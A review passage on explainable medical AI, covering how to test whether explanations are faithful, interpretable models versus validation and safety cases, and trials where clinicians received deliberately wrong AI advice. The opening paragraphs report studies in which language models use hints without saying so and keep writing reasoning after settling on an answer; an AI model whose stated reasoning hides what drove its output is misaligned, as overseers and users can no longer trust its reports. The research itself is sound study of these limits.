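Researchers can also look for evidence in a model's internal numbers, often with a probe, a small model trained to detect one particular fact from them. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes earlier work in which probes predicted whether a model would use a hint roughly as well as a second language model that read all the reasoning, and probes applied after the reasoning did better. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a study that used probes to show that models sometimes settle on an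 answer early and then keep writing reasoning that no longer affects it.

A probe detects only what its developers trained it to find, so researchers can use it to check whether a model used a particular hint, but not to discover what the model used. It may also detect information that is present in the model but does not affect its output. Researchers can test for this by changing the model's internal numbers, or the input, and seeing whether the output changes accordingly.

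The simplest check of an explanation needs no access to the inside of the model. Jia and colleagues' ventilator model rated one patient 0.93, where anything above 0.5 means that ventilation should continue. They then used a search program to look for small changes to the inputs that would reverse the prediction. One solution changed five inputs, including the ventilator's settings and the result of a breathing trial, and lowered the rating to 0.44. Anyone with the model can confirm this by entering the altered values. But this check doesn't establish anything certain about the patient, because changing a ventilator setting to lower the rating might not make the patient any readier to breathe alone.

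Different claims therefore need different checks:

| Claim in an explanation | How to check it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| This part of the image supplied most of the evidence | Recalculate the score where the network allows it, or cover that part | What the model recognised there |
| With normal lactate, the risk would have been 0.2 | Run the same model with a normal value | Whether lowering the lactate would help the patient |
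| The hint changed the answer | Remove the hint and run the model again, or use a probe | Influences that nobody thought to test |
| These are all the reasons | No established method | Almost everything the claim asserts |

A company could offer results from the first three checks as evidence under EXP-17, EASA's objective that explanations be valid. Nobody can yet offer much evidence from the last check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers can measure it only indirectly and different measures can lead to different conclusions.

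### Interpretable models, validation or a safety case

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Jia and colleagues summarise her core argument as being that a post-hoc explanation "must be wrong" in some cases, because if it always matched the model, people could use the explanation and discard the model.

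This is convincing for methods that build a simpler copy of the whole model. It does not rule out accurate answers to narrow questions, such as what the risk would be with normal lactate. The other common reply is that interpretable models perform worse. Jia and colleagues tested this for ventilator weaning by comparing six kinds of model:

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Convolutional neural network | 0.923 |
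| Logistic regression | 0.827 |
| Support vector machine | 0.826 |
| Decision tree | 0.808 |
| Simpler neural network | 0.784 |
| Random forest | 0.748 |

The best opaque model was the most accurate by a wide margin, but logistic regression, which a person can read, beat three other opaque models. A developer who had tried only the simpler neural network would have given up readability for a model less accurate than logistic regression. Jia and colleagues agree with Rudin that developers should choose the interpretable model when performance is similar. Performance was not similar in their case, so they chose the convolutional network.

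Interpretable models also have limits. Jia and colleagues warn that even simple models become hard to follow when they have many inputs. Developers can build some of the explanation into the design of an image model, as with *MedicalPatchNet*, which analyses separate patches of an X-ray, but knowing which patch mattered does not reveal which features of it affected the result. Rudin's argument is therefore strongest for developers and certifiers who work with tables of measurements. A doctor with two minutes gains less from a formula with 25 inputs, but developers and certifiers have time to read every weight and could spot a rule that treats asthma as protective before any patient is at risk.

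In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam called explainability in health care a "false hope" in its current form and gave priority to rigorous validation. According to Jia and colleagues, they pointed out that explanations describe what a model did without showing that it was right. Later X-ray results support them for individual patients, because the model's confidence was a better warning of errors than heat maps were. A doctor deciding how far to trust a sepsis alert also learns more from the share of alerts that are true than from an explanation.

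Validation also covers only the conditions that somebody tested. At the threshold set for the training hospital, one of Chapagai and colleagues' networks caught 42% of cases of fluid in the lungs there, but less than 1% at Stanford. The network still ranked the Stanford patients fairly well, so a new threshold would have recovered much of the loss. Finding this fault required a local test but no heat map. Explanations can help when a model passes its tests for a bad reason, such as relying on a hospital's marks on the images. A developer who looks at what the model relies on might notice the problem.

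Ghassemi and colleagues' position therefore suits end users, and hospitals deciding whether to start using a system. It is less complete as advice to developers, who also need to find out why a model fails.

Jia and colleagues treat explanation as one part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their safety case starts from the claim that the ventilator model gives timely predictions. They break this down into smaller claims about the data, the choice of model, its training and its testing, and support each with evidence, using explanations for some and accuracy figures for others. Jia and colleagues accept Ghassemi and colleagues' point that a description cannot justify a decision, and answer that clinicians have to supply the judgement.

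In one example, the researchers trained the network with and without patients who had needed their breathing tube put back within 48 hours. The two versions disagreed about one test patient, and the version trained without those patients was right. The researchers then estimated which training examples had contributed most to the other version's mistake. Three of the 15 most harmful examples were patients whose tubes had been put back, and the team left this group out of the training data. One test patient is a small basis for that decision, but the method gave the developers a specific suspicion to test further.

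The safety case also cites a ranking of the inputs by importance, which is weaker evidence. The ranking fits clinical expectations, but that only makes it plausible, and Arun and colleagues' average map also looked plausible. Jia and colleagues defend their choice of ranking method on general grounds but do not report a randomisation or removal test on this network. A certifier should ask for one before giving the ranking much weight. Jia and colleagues do not claim that their case is complete, and say the model would need further evidence, often including clinical trials, before use on patients.

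The safety-case approach is the most useful of the three for certifiers, who have months to compare several kinds of evidence and can ask for more. It offers little to a pilot or nurse in the middle of a task beyond the indirect benefit of a better system.

Neither side of this dispute fully meets the needs of accident investigators, who cannot choose a more readable model after the event and cannot explain a particular failure by citing good average performance. But they have time, and if the operator has kept the exact version of the model and its inputs, they can change one input at a time and see when the output changes. They can then get reliable answers about the model without depending on any explanation it displayed. With a language model, they would also need its full reasoning, which the supplier may never have shown to the operator.

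## Clinicians given wrong advice with explanations

Heat maps were a poor automatic warning of errors in chest X-ray models, but a clinician looking at one can apply medical knowledge that an automatic test lacks. Researchers have given clinicians advice known to be wrong to see whether explanations help them catch the errors. In the best-known experiment, explanations made little difference. Later experiments with language models had mixed results, and researchers have begun to test other ways of getting clinicians to check advice.

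### The respiratory failure experiment

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states between April 2022 and January 2023. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

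The clinicians first assessed two cases without AI to give a baseline. They then assessed six cases with a model's ratings, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heat map with each rating and 231 to see the rating alone. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith give the example of a model that rated pneumonia as highly likely if the patient was 80 or older. The heat maps for biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density.

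| Advice | Change from the baseline accuracy of 73.0%, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, rating only | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model, rating and heat map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, rating only | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model, rating and heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Among clinicians given biased advice, those who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who did not, but the difference was not significant, and the plausible range runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The heat maps may have recovered a good part of the loss caused by the biased advice, but they are very unlikely to have recovered all of it. The Hospitalist reports that the biased ratings did harm mainly by reducing specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed more conditions the patients did not have.

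Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the heat maps obviously wrong and expected clinicians to notice. The clinicians did not, possibly because a bright patch over the bones looks suspicious only to someone who knows what a heat map is meant to show.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point loss while arguing that explanations can make people worse at detecting errors. The experiment does not support that argument, because the loss was larger without explanations, at 11.3 points. It also tested only one kind of explanation for one medical problem, and it ended two months after the release of ChatGPT. Language models give their reasons in words, which clinicians may find easier to interpret.

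### Explanations in words

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw answers from GPT-4, now an old model, in different formats. The researchers left the model's mistakes in.

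| Format of GPT-4's answer | GPT-4's diagnosis correct | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was correct | Gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses, each briefly justified | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

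The ranges depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was itself correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's errors. The figures support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists repeated wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a diagnosis that had little or no explanation. The step-by-step group did better partly because GPT-4 was right more often in that format, and partly because radiologists accepted more of its correct answers. The format still had an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy, but the researchers found no significant advantage when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 had been equally right or wrong in every format. GPT-4 got only four of the 20 cases wrong in the step-by-step format,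 so radiologists had few errors to catch.

The list of five diagnoses may have done badly because it looked complete. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that radiologists kept to the named options even when none fitted well. In the flight-planning experiments, an early suggestion similarly narrowed some pilots' search for routes.

Some of these radiologists might have made the same mistakes without GPT-4. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured how often doctors and software make the same mistake by coincidence. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, with or without an assistant that displayed possible diagnoses and brief reasons. In the consultations without the display, the software still generated suggestions, but the doctors could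 not see them. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations with the display and 38.8% without it. The difference was not statistically significant, and about two-thirds of the matches with the display could have been coincidence. The assistant also helped doctors include the correct diagnosis among their top three, which they did in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. One of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

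A more general experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), separately measured how written explanations affected responses to correct and wrong advice. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Average performance improved because most of the advice was correct, but participants showed no sign of being better at telling correct advice from wrong.

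### Confidence, time and what a clinician can check

Explanations can make clinicians more confident without changing their decisions. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimated the age of a fetus first on their own, then with a model's prediction, and finally with an explanation as well. The explanation did not significantly change how much they relied on the model or said they trusted it, but their confidence rose. Practice may partly explain this, since they were doing the task for the third time. Those who found the explanations helpful became more confident about some estimates and less confident about others, as would be expected if they were using the explanations to judge each estimate.

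In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. When they changed their assessment, it was often because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. A highlighted finding gives residents something to look at again, whereas a level of suspicion may only reassure them.

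Checking advice also takes time. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to advice that is harder to verify. A long explanation can add to the work if the clinician has to check each step. In the Spanish experiment, consultations took 10.7% longer with the assistant, even though doctors could ignore everything it displayed.

An explanation is therefore most likely to expose an error if it includes a claim the clinician can check quickly and independently. For example, a radiologist can check a language model's statement that there is fluid around the left lung by looking at the scan. This works even if the written reasoning does not match what the model computed, but it will not reveal an influence that the explanation leaves out, such as a tendency to diagnose pneumonia in anyone over 80. The heat maps in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment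 contained a clue to that bias, but clinicians had to work out for themselves what a bright patch over the bones meant. A sentence saying that the rating depended mainly on the patient's age would have been much easier to question.

### Experience and training

Experience offers only partial protection against wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

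Expertise may also affect how people respond to explanations. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments by Xu and colleagues on diagnosing skin conditions. Among people who saw explanations, some written by a language model, lay participants showed more automation bias, while experienced doctors resisted wrong advice better. A doctor can check the reasons against what they know about skin disease, but a lay person can judge them by little except how convincing the reasons sound.

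Doctors trained to evaluate AI output critically were still misled by wrong advice in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had received this training as part of a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the others after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

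Part of that loss may come from lacking good advice, because the comparison group received only correct recommendations and nobody worked without AI. All the doctors in the trial had taken the course, so it may have reduced the harm without preventing it. Practising on cases with known errors might work better than a general course, but the trial did not test this.

### Withholding doubtful advice

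*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies for over-reliance into those that make people weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is. Withholding doubtful predictions is meant to make people weigh the evidence. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour and colleagues returned to respiratory failure with 259 clinicians. Each clinician saw three cases without AI, then six with a model's ratings. Three of those six included a rating the researchers had identified as potentially harmful. One group saw these ratings. The other group instead saw a message that the model "defers to you", while the patient's other ratings stayed visible.

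The table covers only the decisions for which the model's rating was potentially harmful:

| | No AI | Harmful rating shown | Harmful rating withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the ratings removed the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more of the treatments that patients needed. They missed 42 out of every 100 after the message, compared with 31 when they worked without AI. Some may have read the message as a sign that the condition was absent, although all had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. They may also have focused on the conditions that still had ratings and paid less attention to the one that did not. Leaving a patient's pneumonia untreated could be a worse error than giving an unnecessary course of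 antibiotics.

Missed treatments increased by 13 points among clinicians who had not used decision-support tools before, but by only 2 points among those who had. Familiarity with the tools may help, but the clinicians who had used them were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to compare the two groups reliably.

A real system would probably be worse at choosing which ratings to withhold. The researchers used the known diagnoses to hide every incorrect rating, and also hid a few correct ones to imitate an imperfect system. Hospital software would have to identify its likely errors without the correct diagnosis, and the chest X-ray networks' confidence predicted their errors only modestly well.

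### Deciding first and showing a reliability rating

Another way to make clinicians think for themselves is to ask for their answer before they see the advice. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested this with 70 American doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's opinion and revising their answers. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, which was not significantly different from the other group's final score.

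On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, doctors who saw the AI's advice first scored 8.9 points higher than those who decided first. They also took about a minute less per case, but that difference was not significant. GPT-4 alone scored close to 90% on these cases, and the researchers did not insert errors into its advice. The experiment therefore measured what doctors lose by deciding first when the advice is mostly good, but could not show how much deciding first protects against bad advice.

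The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but the answer unexpectedly influenced its analysis. In a sample of cases, GPT-4's own list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, compared with 3% when it had not. A designer could avoid this by running the model before giving it the doctor's answer.

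There is more direct evidence on showing clinicians how reliable the advice is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw the chatbot's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

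Three language models of different families produced the rating, so it gave doctors a check from outside the system that had produced the advice. It did not explain the recommendation. This kind of check requires running more models, and it may fail when they make the same mistake. A green light on a wrong diagnosis could then make a doctor less careful than no light would. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it cannot show which of them helped.

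### One recommendation or several options

Pilots' associations want AI systems to present options instead of a single outcome. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea with 228 critical care physicians. The physicians decided how much fluid to give patients with sepsis and whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers chose complex cases, in which their model often gave poor advice, and five specialists rated every possible treatment beforehand.

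| Advice shown | Physicians who chose an optimal treatment | Expected result of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw one recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. No format was significantly better or worse than no advice, so the experiment does not show that the model helped. The results are evidence against the assumption that offering options makes people think more carefully. Several physicians who saw two or three options complained that the options conflicted, and the researchers suspect that making sense of the advice took attention away from the patient.

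Physicians who saw one poor recommendation often chose a neighbouring treatment, for instance by accepting the amount of fluid but changing the drugs. Sivaraman and colleagues call this adaptation, and the adapted plans were often optimal. A study that recorded only whether physicians followed the advice would have missed it. Physicians still over-relied on the AI to some extent. They chose exactly the recommended treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% without AI, and did not do so significantly more often when the advice was good.

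### From written cases to hospital wards

Nearly all these experiments used written cases or simulated patients. A clinician on a ward can examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague, any of which might expose a wrong recommendation. They may also be more careful because a mistake could hurt someone. But they have less time to check because they are interrupted and have several patients at once.

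Evidence from real consultations is limited. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who had not. This suggests that doctors were not copying the assessments wholesale. But the test did not measure how often the chatbot was wrong or whether doctors noticed, so it cannot show that they would catch errors.

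The experimenters also chose how often the advice was wrong, which affects whether AI appears to help or harm. In Jabbour and colleagues' first experiment, half the AI-assisted cases came from biased models. Their results can be reweighted for other proportions:

| Share of cases with biased advice | Rating only | Rating and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Half, as in the experiment | −4.2 points | −2.4 points |
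| One in five | +0.1 points | +1.7 points |
| One in twenty | +2.2 points | +3.7 points |

On these figures, the AI improves average accuracy when biased advice is rare. This assumes that clinicians respond to rare errors as they do to common ones, which is probably too optimistic, because people are likely to check less when advice is usually good. An average can also hide harm to one group. For example, a model biased by age might do well overall while misleading clinicians about most of their oldest patients.

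### The case for better explanations

Supporters of explainable AI can reply that these experiments tested poor explanations, and so do not show that explanations in general fail. Heat maps do not show what the model recognised, and few hospital doctors have learned to read them. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, found positive effects on diagnostic performance in 23 of the 34 studies that measured effects on decisions. Spitzer and colleagues' results show that the format of an explanation can matter a good deal.

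The review's count is weaker support than it appears. Many of the studies compared clinicians' accuracy before and after they received help, so some of the improvement may have come from the prediction rather than the explanation. In one, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included a heat map, but this does not show how much the heat map contributed. Even a comparison of advice with and without explanations can favour explanations merely because they persuade people to accept advice that is usually right.

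The heat maps in the 2023 experiment correctly showed that the biased models were using irrelevant features, which is what a clinician needed to know. The reply is therefore strongest as a claim about how explanations are presented. Researchers could test it by giving clinicians the same ratings from a biased model with a heat map, with a plain sentence naming the patient's age as the main reason, or with no explanation, and counting how many wrong and how many correct ratings each group rejects.

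Jabbour told The Hospitalist that researchers should also validate models carefully to find biased behaviour before hospitals use them. Heat maps may be more useful at that stage, because a developer who compares hundreds of them could notice the same bright patch over the bones in patients over 80, whether or not they have pneumonia.
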